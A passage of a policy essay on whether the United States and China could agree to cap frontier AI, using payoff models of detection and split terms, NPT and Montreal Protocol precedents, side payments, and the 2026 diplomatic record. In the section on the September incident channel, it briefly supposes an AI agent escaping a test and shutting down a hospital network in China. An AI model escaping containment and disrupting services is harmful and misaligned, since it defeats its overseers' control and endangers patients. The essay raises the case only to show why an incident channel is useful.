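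| Chance of catastrophe | Race payoffs (leading, trailing) | Split that needs least detection | Detection needed at that split | What happens with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71, 14 | 74 : 26 | 0.84 | Leading state refuses |
| 10% | 62, 8 | 68 : 32 | 0.67 | Leading state refuses |
| 15% | 53, 2 | 62 : 38 | 0.47 | Leading state refuses |
| 20% | 44, −4 | 56 : 44 | 0.25 | Both sign; needs detection of 0.63 |
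| 25% | 35, −10 | 50 : 50 | 0 | Both sign; neither gains by cheating |

With an equal split, the leading state refuses to sign when *p* is below one-sixth. Between one-sixth and one-quarter, it signs, but the agreement needs verification. Above one-quarter, neither state gains by cheating on a partner that complies. The states can therefore be afraid enough to accept the terms but not afraid enough to comply without verification.

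At 20 percent, the trailing state expects to lose 4 if it races but would lose 20 if it stopped while its rival continued, so it races anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this kind of situation the "suicide region" and doubts that voluntary pauses would help, because such pauses leave the payoffs unchanged. Inspections can change the payoffs by making a secret advance less likely to succeed.

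When *p* is above one-quarter, the game is a stag hunt, so verification is still useful as reassurance. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and the states split the gains equally. The leading state will hold back only if it is at least 85 percent sure that its rival will do the same, while the trailing state needs to be only 58 percent sure. The leading state needs more reassurance because it gives up better odds by stopping. If the leading state gets 56 percent of the gains instead, each state needs to be 78 percent sure. So terms and verification still affect each other even when a state can no longer gain by cheating on a partner that complies.

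All these calculations depend on the danger governments perceive. If the real chance of catastrophe is 30 percent but both governments believe it is 10 percent, they will bargain and cheat as the 10 percent row predicts. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate the risk of losing control of it.

The two governments may also disagree about the chance. If the leading state puts it at 5 percent and the trailing state puts it at 20 percent, the leading state will refuse any share below 71, and the split that needs the least detection is about 79 to 21. If both put it at 20 percent, that split is 56 to 44. Evidence for a higher chance therefore mostly improves the leading state's terms if it convinces only the trailing state.

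*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* argues that concern about AI is rising, and cites open letters from researchers, polls of Americans, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. This evidence suggests that more people take the danger seriously. But the declaration committed its signatories to far less than a pause, and none of the evidence shows that any government thinks the danger is large enough to justify giving up a lead.

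A more dangerous race does not always make an agreement easier to keep. In one of Gan's scenarios, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a three-year pause carries about 2 percent. If the follower cheated early in this pause, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race. The follower knows this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous.

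### Assumptions behind the example

The worked example avoids Gan's problem by assuming that a race between two states is no more dangerous than one state advancing alone. A state that catches its rival cheating therefore always does better by racing too. If a second racer added enough danger, that state might do better by not racing, and then detection would no longer deter cheating.

The example also assumes that a secret project is certain to win for either state, which overstates the trailing state's chances. If the trailing state's project would win only 60 percent of the time, the split that needs the least detection would move to 72 : 28, and inspectors would have to catch only 44 percent of attempts. If a state that was caught also lost 20 through sanctions, the 68 : 32 split would need a detection rate of about one half instead of two-thirds.

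The severity of catastrophe matters even more. The example makes catastrophe as bad as winning is good, but many people would consider extinction far worse. If each state's loss from catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, the leading state accepts an equal split once the chance of catastrophe is above about 3 percent, and neither state gains by cheating once it is above about 5 percent. This is why people who agree on the logic can disagree about whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

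Each state in the example cares only about its own payoff. At a 68:32 split, the leading state gains 6 compared with a race and the trailing state gains 24. If the leading state subtracts more than a quarter of the trailing state's gain from its own, it will refuse that split. It might accept 77:23, which gives each state a gain of 15, but inspectors would then have to catch 79 percent of attempts to cheat. Concern for relative gains can therefore make an agreement harder to verify.

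Finally, the two states can divide the 100 however they like, but control over frontier AI may not be so easy to divide. Suppose the only possible agreements are an equal cap, worth 50 to each state, and a freeze, worth 80 to the leading state and 20 to the trailing one. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the leading state refuses the cap, and the freeze holds only if inspectors catch at least 83 percent of attempts to cheat.

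## Whether payments or shared technology can make up for unequal costs

A payment could improve either of the two agreements in the last example. Under the equal cap, the leading state gets 50 and refuses, because it expects 62 from a race. If the trailing state gave it something worth 18, the split would become 68 : 32, which both would accept. Under the freeze, which splits the gains 80 : 20, a payment of 12 from the leading state to the trailing state would lead to the same split, and inspectors would have to catch 67 percent of attempts to cheat instead of 83 percent. If real states could pay each other this easily, they would only disagree about the size of the payment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) tried something similar by offering civilian technology in return for restraint, as did the Montreal Protocol by paying poorer countries to stop using CFCs.

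### Reactors in return for restraint

The NPT, in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to share equipment, materials and knowledge. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

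Some of the technology promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty arrived. The IAEA has helped countries set up cancer radiotherapy, and in the 1990s it helped Zanzibar wipe out the tsetse fly on its main island by releasing sterile males. But the agency's fund for this work depends on voluntary contributions, and in the early 2020s it aimed to raise roughly €90 million a year for more than 140 countries. Countries got power reactors mostly through ordinary sales, and only about thirty run them. Article V of the treaty also promised the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for jobs such as digging canals, but nobody ever delivered those benefits.

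The suppliers later narrowed the offer. In 1974 India, which had refused to join the NPT, tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of sensitive equipment even to NPT members. Many developing countries saw this as a breach of Article IV. In 2008 the group exempted India from its rules, giving a country that had rejected the treaty much of the trade that the treaty offered as a reward for joining. The nuclear powers' arsenals had also kept growing until the mid-1980s.

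Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. Shared technology probably explains only part of the difference, since many members never wanted a bomb, and American protection gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less need for one. The clearest sign that supply mattered came in the mid-1970s, when South Korea cancelled plans to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after American officials threatened to withhold reactor finance and military support. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would rely on the same kind of pressure.

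Researchers often use nuclear history as a model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. One proposal, "Chips for Peace", would have a group of states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and deny chips to countries outside the group. Another, NPT+, would let a limited number of states have advanced AI, with rules on its use and benefits for the rest.

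The review also covers the Baruch Plan, a nuclear bargain that failed. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused, and one of the works Hatz reviewed concludes that it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The same work argues that the NPT became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

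Suppliers have more trouble sharing only the useful part of AI than of nuclear technology, and this is the most important difference between the two for the question of payment. A country can run a nuclear power station on imported fuel without being able to make a weapon, but a general-purpose AI model that helps a hospital may also help someone attack a computer network.

### Paying factories to change

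In 1987 developing countries used few CFCs, but China and India expected to use many more as their people bought refrigerators, and both stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until rich members offered money. In 1990 the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. It covers the "incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra money a refrigerator factory spends to switch to another coolant. The budget for the first three years was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

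The Montreal Protocol's rules protected both donors and recipients. Each group holds seven seats on the committee that runs the fund, and a contested vote needs a majority of each. The treaty states that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on the promised money and technology, so a recipient that received neither had a recognized excuse for not complying. Members also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive.

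Rich countries have paid more than $4 billion into the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund since 1991, and developing countries had almost entirely stopped making and using CFCs by the 2010 deadline. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million, in instalments, to close its CFC factories, and China closed them ahead of schedule. But emissions of one CFC rose again after 2012, and scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The payments had closed the known factories, but new ones had opened and were discovered only through monitoring. Emissions fell after the discovery led to a crackdown.

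The fund had an easier task than an AI fund would have. Chemical companies already had substitutes, engineers could estimate the cost of converting a factory, and no country's security depended on CFCs. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. American officials at first opposed the fund because they did not want it to set a precedent for paying for climate policy, and the final text states that the arrangement does not prejudge what members might do about other environmental problems.

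### Why discoveries might work where money fails

The Montreal donors had little to gain by breaking their promise, but the leader in a technology race might gain a lot. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a race in which the winner gains privately while the danger falls on many others. They find that rivals can sometimes avoid such a race if the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares discoveries of other kinds. This bargain can work without an outside enforcer or perfect monitoring.

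An example with invented numbers shows how a promise of money can fail. Suppose the laggard has a 30 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and the leader promises to pay it 20 in two years if it stops now. By then the laggard would have fallen further behind and would have only a 10 percent chance if the race resumed. The leader would lose 10 on average by breaking its promise and 20 by keeping it. A laggard that foresees this will not stop. If the leader instead shares enough technology to keep the laggard's chance at 30 percent, the leader would lose 30 on average by breaking the bargain, so it has a reason to go on sharing.

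Stafford and Trager find that when being first is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. For example, a laggard with a 2 percent chance of winning poses so little threat that the leader may prefer to race. A laggard with a 48 percent chance would give up a great deal by agreeing not to race, and even a minor discovery might put it in front. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Whether that gap falls between these extremes depends on how fast a laggard can catch up and how much winning is worth, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

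Shared technology is also an awkward form of compensation in an AI agreement. Advances in chip design would keep the trailing state close enough to the frontier to threaten to resume racing, but they would also help it run a secret project. Advances in medicine are safer to share but would do little to preserve that threat.

### Benefits and power

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) identifies three motives behind proposals to share AI's gains. Some supporters want faster growth in poorer countries. Others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI themselves. Leading states want allies, customers and support for their own rules, and may offer access to AI in return for a promise to follow safety standards.

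A government or company could share money, access to finished systems, or the resources for building new ones, such as chips, data and expertise. Money gives recipients the most freedom but doesn't help them shape the technology. Access is relatively easy to provide, though it may add little to what companies would have sold anyway. In early 2025, moderate monthly use of one leading model cost about $18, or roughly 9 percent of monthly output per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, but a cheaper model would have been useless to many of the roughly one-third of the world's people who lacked reliable internet.

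Dennis and colleagues call all of these benefit sharing. In treaty negotiations, it helps to reserve that term for transfers that leave the balance of power largely unchanged, and to call the rest power sharing. Subsidizing an Indian hospital's use of an American model would be benefit sharing. Power sharing would include giving another state the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), a large supply of chips, or a veto over what the leading state trains next. The distinction is blurry because a large enough payment also buys power.

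A country with no frontier AI of its own might sign an agreement in return for benefits, but a country that has to close a frontier programme is giving up power and would probably want power in exchange.

### Technology that spreads and promises that don't last

Both kinds of sharing can spread the danger the agreement is meant to limit. More people could misuse powerful systems, and new developers might neglect safety to compete. Dennis and colleagues note that sharing may start a race, because a trailing state that moves closer to the leader has a better chance of winning.

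The usual precaution when sharing a model is to let recipients use it over the internet while the owner keeps the weights and can block dangerous requests. Governments could also share narrow tools, such as those for farming or detecting epidemics. They could share safety technology too, but rivals can't always transfer it without revealing secrets. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, draws on American nuclear assistance to argue that complex safety methods require scientists to pass on know-how in person, and that they can do so without exposing sensitive information only after close cooperation has built trust.

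The giver can withdraw controlled access to a model if the recipient breaks the agreement. That makes access safer to give than model weights or cash, which the giver couldn't take back, but it also makes access less reliable compensation. A government that had rebuilt its hospitals and tax offices around a foreign model would have to worry about losing it.

Governments have a poor record of keeping promises to pay. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of spending 0.7 percent of national income on foreign aid. A closer parallel is the 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea, in which North Korea froze its plutonium reactors and was promised 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year and two new power reactors. Some oil arrived late, and the new reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working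 on uranium enrichment, and the United States and its partners stopped the oil. Each side could say that the other had failed to deliver by the time North Korea announced, in January 2003, that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Inspectors have to catch more attempts to cheat when a state doubts that it will be paid. If the trailing state sees only an even chance of receiving the payment of 12 under the freeze, it values the payment at 6, and the share of attempts that inspectors have to catch rises from 67 to 75 percent.

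Small instalments can help because neither side risks much at once, and having a third party hold the money can also help. But these methods work only while the leader would lose something by breaking the bargain. If one state gained so large an advantage that nobody could punish it, it could keep both the money and the technology.

Payments can also reward the wrong behaviour. Under the Kyoto Protocol, companies in rich countries could meet their emissions limits by paying factories, mostly in China and India, to destroy HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a coolant. The payments far exceeded the cost of destroying the gas, and some factories produced more of it to be paid for destroying it. A state that expected compensation for closing AI projects would have a similar reason to start new ones.

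### When no price is high enough

In the worked example, the two states can always find a payment that leaves both better off than racing, because the agreement removes a danger that hurts both. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, an equal cap leaves the leading state 12 below its race payoff and the trailing state 42 above its own. Any payment between 12 and 42 from the trailing state to the leading state would therefore benefit both.

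This depends on a lone victory being worth no more than the 100 that the states would share. Suppose that dominating the world makes victory worth 150. The leading state then expects 98 from a race and the trailing state 17. To bring the leading state from 50 to 98, the trailing state would have to pay 48, which would leave it with 2, so it would rather race. No payment works once a lone victory is worth more than about 133.

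Whether a deal is possible depends more on beliefs about power than on wealth. China could offer trade concessions or guaranteed supplies of rare earths, metals for which American manufacturers depend on China. An American government might accept such an offer if it saw AI as another important industry, but would refuse it if it expected AI to determine who dominates the century.

### Assets that governments don't own

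The payment also has to reach those who would bear the loss. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund paid for work at particular factories, and governments owned the nuclear powers' weapons. Private companies and their investors own most frontier AI, so a payment to their government might not compensate them.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. That is roughly a hundred times what rich countries have paid into the ozone fund since 1991. Anthropic would not lose all of that under a cap, since it could use much of the computing power to run existing models, but compensating every developer for its expected profits would still cost a government an enormous amount. American law also protects owners whose property the government seizes more than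 companies whose profits a regulation reduces.

Companies would also have to give up money for transfers in the opposite direction, from the industry to the rest of the world. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. This promise is easier to obtain while such profits are remote, because it costs companies little, but directors may later object that it conflicts with their duty to shareholders. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and assigned any excess to its non-profit parent, then dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Dennis and colleagues also describe taxes on AI profits and a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Neither depends on companies' goodwill, but both would need support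 from voters who might prefer to keep the money at home.

### Countries that want their own frontier AI

Some governments may not want to be paid. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Adrien Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), addresses mid-sized economies with strong research but too little computing power to compete alone. (Adrien Abecassis is not the MIRI researcher David Abecassis.) They put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. They argue that a country without frontier AI must either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose suppliers can copy its data, reduce the service or cut it off, or avoid those systems and risk its economy and armed forces falling behind.

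The blueprint proposes a joint project, with precedents including the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. Members would pool computing power, data and researchers, and share the resulting models. A leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and is projected to cost $6.6 billion in 2028, while the cost of the leading cluster of chips is projected to rise from $3 billion to more than $20 billion. A group of countries could afford this more easily than any one of them.

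The plan would not end dependency soon, because it assumes that American companies will keep selling chips to its members. Its evidence on talent is also weaker than it looks. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 work in or come from countries other than the United States and China, but some of them have moved to American companies and may not want to leave.

A joint project could complicate an agreement between the leaders by adding another developer that has to sign. It would also give its members something to bargain with, which is part of its purpose. Setting the same low cap for every developer might satisfy some members more cheaply than any payment, unless the leaders kept bigger models they had built before the cap.

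### The charge of dependency

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) object that sharing may reproduce the dependency it is meant to relieve. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic resources for research but usually failed to get a share of the resulting products, such as those used against pandemics. They expect the United States and China to use AI to win influence, much as both use foreign aid.

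Dennis and colleagues take the charge seriously, warning that a leading state could restrict trade in a technology that would have spread anyway, then offer to lift the restriction in return for concessions. They also note that conditions on shared chips, such as monitoring, limit what recipients can do with them. They propose involving recipients in the design and making commitments that the giver can't easily abandon. The Multilateral Fund's equal voting is a working example, although its donors had less reason to want control than states leading in AI do.

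Another reply is that refusing to share technology would not make poorer countries independent, since most would still buy foreign systems or go without AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij themselves want better terms for sharing, not an end to it. They suggest that India could use its huge market to demand such terms.

An agreement between the leaders might weaken that bargaining position. Minnich (2025), in *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer*, argues that rivalry between the United States and China gives both a reason to trade technology for political support in developing countries. If a lasting agreement lowered the tension, the two powers would have less reason to do so. Countries made safer by a cap could therefore lose some of the technology the race had brought them.

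### Who could be paid

The table sets out who might compensate the main losers, and how.

| Loser | Who could pay | In what | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, under a freeze | United States | Monitored chips, looser export controls, discoveries outside frontier AI | Plausible if inspectors can check how China uses the chips |
| United States, under a low equal cap | China | Trade concessions, secure supplies of rare earths | Poor if American leaders expect victory to bring dominance |
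| Frontier developers | Their own governments | Cash for surplus chips, public contracts | Good for equipment, poor for expected profits |
| Owners of small chip clusters | Their own governments | Cash or subsidized hosting | Good, because the sums are small |
| Middle powers | United States and China | Guaranteed access, votes, help with a joint project under the cap | Plausible, but the leaders would have to share some power |
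| Countries with little AI computing | Leading states and their companies | Money, internet access, cheap use of models | Affordable, but donors may not keep paying |

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes channeling payments to the poorest countries through AI development funds at the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. Small sums could do a lot in those countries. In 2024 the United States promised $100 million through a partnership for AI in developing countries, a tiny fraction of what one developer spends on computing.

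The countries that are cheapest to compensate are mostly those whose refusal would matter least to an agreement on frontier AI. The American government and the leading developers have the most power to block one, and they would also be the most expensive to compensate. Among the states that could block an agreement, China is the most promising case for compensation because the United States controls things China wants, including advanced chips. But those chips would help China catch up if the agreement failed, so American negotiators would probably offer them only in instalments, and only while inspectors could see where they went.

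## Which theory better fits what governments have done about AI so far

No government has signed a cap on frontier AI, so nobody can check whether states would comply with one. But governments have made weaker agreements, passed national laws and refused proposals, and these choices are some evidence of what stops them from agreeing to a cap. The table lists four possible obstacles and how governments would probably behave if each were the main one.

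| Main obstacle | What governments should do |
|---|---|
| Fear of cheating | Ask for limits with inspections, and avoid costly rules at home until rivals adopt them too |
| Dispute over terms | If leading, refuse to give up the lead however good the inspections; if trailing, ask for equality and technology |
| Domestic interests | Regulate where the losers are weak, and soften rules that hurt important industries |
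| Disbelief in the danger | Show little interest in limits, even on favourable terms, until an accident changes their minds |

Shallow agreements are consistent with both theories. Downs and colleagues expect states to sign agreements they will find easy to keep, while distributional theorists expect them to sign agreements that hurt few people. The proposals governments have refused, and the reasons they gave, are therefore better evidence than the agreements they have signed.

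### The September agreement

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article, quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical. The main difference is that the American statement calls the technology "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but kept using "artificial intelligence". An agreement that set a compute threshold would not allow this kind of difference, because both governments would have to use the same threshold.

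The agreement commits the US and China to one more meeting and to creating the incident channel. It sets no limits on training and provides for no inspections or penalties. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other.

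An incident channel leaves few parties worse off. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a hospital network in China. Without a warning, Chinese officials might mistake the accident for an attack. Both governments gain from avoiding that mistake, no company has to slow down, and the American lead stays the same.

Some burdens would appear once the channel was in use. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other. Companies might have to reveal embarrassing failures or technical secrets. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

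Either government could also abuse the channel by hiding an accident or passing off a deliberate attack as one. They agreed to it anyway, presumably because a false report would leave a state not much worse off than no report. Fear of cheating could still prevent an agreement under which a deceived state would fall behind in the race.

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He said the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, both governments hope to do well out of continued competition, which is a problem of terms. Trump's comments after the summit support this view. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American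 lead at a year or more, well above Finke's estimate of seven months. If Trump overestimates the lead, he will also overestimate what the United States can gain from a race, and so demand more from an agreement.

Trade negotiators run the US-China AI dialogue. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it, and the two sides held a first session during trade talks from 20 to 23 September. The same officials negotiate over tariffs and rare earths, so they are well placed to arrange side payments, but they have not announced any trade concession in return for limits on AI.

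### Shenzhen in November

The next round was due in November, when Trump visited Shenzhen for a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. It is unclear from public accounts whether officials also held a formal session of the dialogue, or whether the incident channel is working.

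The main reported result came from Bessent, who said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's official account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Trump said that at least minimal safety measures would be good, but that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

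Outsiders would find it very hard to verify that an officer had really considered a machine's recommendation before acting on it. If fear of cheating were decisive, we would expect the two leaders to have avoided this promise. They could make it because it requires so little of them. Bessent spoke of "major" military actions, which lets each government decide what is major, and he said the promise had nothing to do with competition between the two countries.

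Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports Bessent's remark that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, while it develops its own. American negotiators were withholding chip access, the most obvious thing to offer in return for Chinese restraint, and China may want that access less than outsiders assume. But Bessent had a reason to play down the effect of the restrictions. Chinese officials may also be steering buyers towards domestic chip makers, in which case weak orders are poor evidence of what the country's AI developers want.

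### What each power refuses

In a 2026 analysis, the London policy institute Chatham House argues that neither the United States nor China can currently accept an enforceable agreement. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them by domestic law, so it has no incentive to constrain them by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

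Fear of cheating doesn't explain the American position as Chatham House describes it, because perfect inspections would not change it. Trump's statements suggest several other explanations. His refusal to open up while the US leads is about the terms of an agreement. *Bessent* (Frudd 2026) reports that after the Shenzhen summit he said he would support "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That is close to what Colgan and colleagues would predict, since the value belongs to companies and their investors. At the summit he called the technology "almost completely good", which suggests that he doesn't think the danger is very large. Politicians often give several reasons for a decision they made for one, so we can't tell from his remarks which of these matters most.

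Bessent takes the danger of AI cyberattacks seriously, but he said that Chinese models were behind them and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Better evidence about the risks of AI in general might not persuade him to limit American developers unless it also covered American systems.

China's objection is to the inspections themselves, not to the risk that the United States would cheat. This resembles the case in Gan's model where a country declines an agreement because it would lose more from the inspections than it would gain from the pause. Compliance theorists might answer the objection with less intrusive methods, since inspectors can largely check a compute cap without seeing model weights. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models, so the secrets at stake are mainly their training methods and unpublished systems. If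 China rejected a cap that required only these lighter inspections, secrecy would no longer be a convincing explanation. The United States has not offered such a cap, so Chatham House's account of China's position remains untested.

Chatham House expects serious governance to come only after a crisis, once politicians have more to lose from inaction than from coordination. The events of 2026 partly support this. Two months after the attack on Hugging Face, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. But the leaders were due to meet anyway and wanted results to announce. The response to the attack was also only a promise to communicate.

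### National laws without a treaty

Governments have begun regulating AI at home without a treaty. China's rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023. The European Union's AI Act entered into force a year later, and California and New York passed laws on frontier AI in 2025. These measures count against the idea that governments wait for a treaty before they act, an idea Aklin and Mildenberger also rejected for climate policy.

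These laws require much less than a cap would. China's rules require providers of services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment, and their output must reflect "core socialist values". The government gets that control over information whatever other countries do, so the rules aren't evidence that it would accept a loss for everyone's safety. The EU, California and New York place special duties on developers of models trained with more than about 10²⁵ FLOP (in the EU) or 10²⁶ FLOP (in the two states), but they allow training above those levels. In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, even a government that free-rides will take the first steps that require little sacrifice.

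In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a weaker bill, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's legislature passed a bill forbidding the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

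Domestic interests explain this pattern well, because the demanding provisions failed and those acceptable to companies survived. But Newsom said he objected to the 2024 bill because it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. Both governors may also have worried that AI companies would move to other states, which is a milder form of the fear that restraint only helps competitors.

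Illinois went further in 2025 by banning the use of AI to provide therapy. The sellers of therapy chatbots had far less influence than the frontier developers, and the state's social workers, who had an obvious interest in the ban, supported it.

The reporting duties in California and New York are the kind of domestic system that Triolo says an incident channel needs. But companies report to state agencies, and the channel with China belongs to the federal government. Trump has also tried to stop states from regulating AI at all, which could weaken a source of information for his own agreement if he succeeded.

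### Why Europe delayed

In 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, from August 2026 to December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, to August 2028. Chatham House attributes the EU's wider shift away from safety to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash, and anxiety about holding back growth.

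The managerial school would point to a lack of capacity. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, and governments had little money for the work. Chatham House reports that the EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, while the digital industry spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025. Most regulators lack the computing power to test frontier models themselves, so they rely on what developers tell them.

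The EU's choice of which duties to postpone helps to separate these causes. It kept the timetable for developers of general-purpose models, although the largest of these developers are American. If European officials had mainly feared American retaliation, we would expect them to have relaxed those duties first. Instead, they gave more time to a much wider group of businesses, many of them European, which fits an explanation based on domestic interests better. The inference isn't secure, because American companies also sell high-risk systems, and late standards were a real problem for the duties that the EU delayed. But an earlier episode also suggests that domestic interests mattered. While the EU was still writing the act, France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken its requirements for foundation models, the large models on which developers build other systems. Both countries cited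 competitiveness, and both had start-ups building such models.

Competitiveness also depends on what other countries do. European companies could argue that strict rules would lose them business to American and Chinese rivals, and the argument was stronger when the United States had no comparable rules. Britain's government promised to regulate AI, then turned to attracting American investment and aligning its business rules with those of the United States. Aklin and Mildenberger found that other governments continued their climate policies when the United States withdrew. Some of the richest governments, by contrast, relaxed or delayed their AI rules, so AI policy fits the free-riding theory somewhat better than climate policy does. But fear of losing business, fear of American punishment and lobbying by companies that cite foreign competition can each lead governments to relax or delay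 rules.

### Carrying on without Washington

International bodies continued their work despite American opposition. In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. That August the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A month later, the American official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI. The General Assembly still appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, although the United States voted against the appointments.

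Neither UN body can restrict a developer. The panel assesses evidence, and the dialogue gives governments a place to talk. A country without frontier developers risks almost nothing by supporting these bodies and gains some influence, so its support is weak evidence that it would accept a cap. Chatham House finds that many poorer countries prioritize access to AI infrastructure and computing power over making their own rules, and that middle powers have become somewhat less interested in strict governance because they fear losing access to frontier technology.

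In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai, and warned that a few countries and companies might monopolize the technology. After the September 2026 summit, China's foreign ministry again called for a fairer system with a central role for the United Nations, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Kratsios welcomed dialogue with China but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

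This is the clearest sign in the record of a dispute over terms. In a large organization, most members would lack frontier AI and would probably want the shared technology that China promises. The leading state would have one vote among many there, whereas in talks between two powers it can use its AI chips and its lead in the technology to bargain. Each government therefore prefers the setting where it would get better terms.

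However, if disagreement over terms were the main obstacle to a cap, the two governments should by now have produced rival drafts, as the United States and Japan did over the size of their fleets. American officials could propose a freeze and Chinese officials a low equal cap, but neither government has publicly proposed either one. This suggests that they don't think the danger justifies a cap, even on terms that would suit them. Fear of cheating could also explain the silence because, as Fearon points out, governments rarely start serious talks on a deal they expect others to break. Better inspection technology would help tell these explanations apart. If inspectors could reliably detect large secret training runs and still neither government proposed a cap, fear of cheating would no longer be a good explanation.
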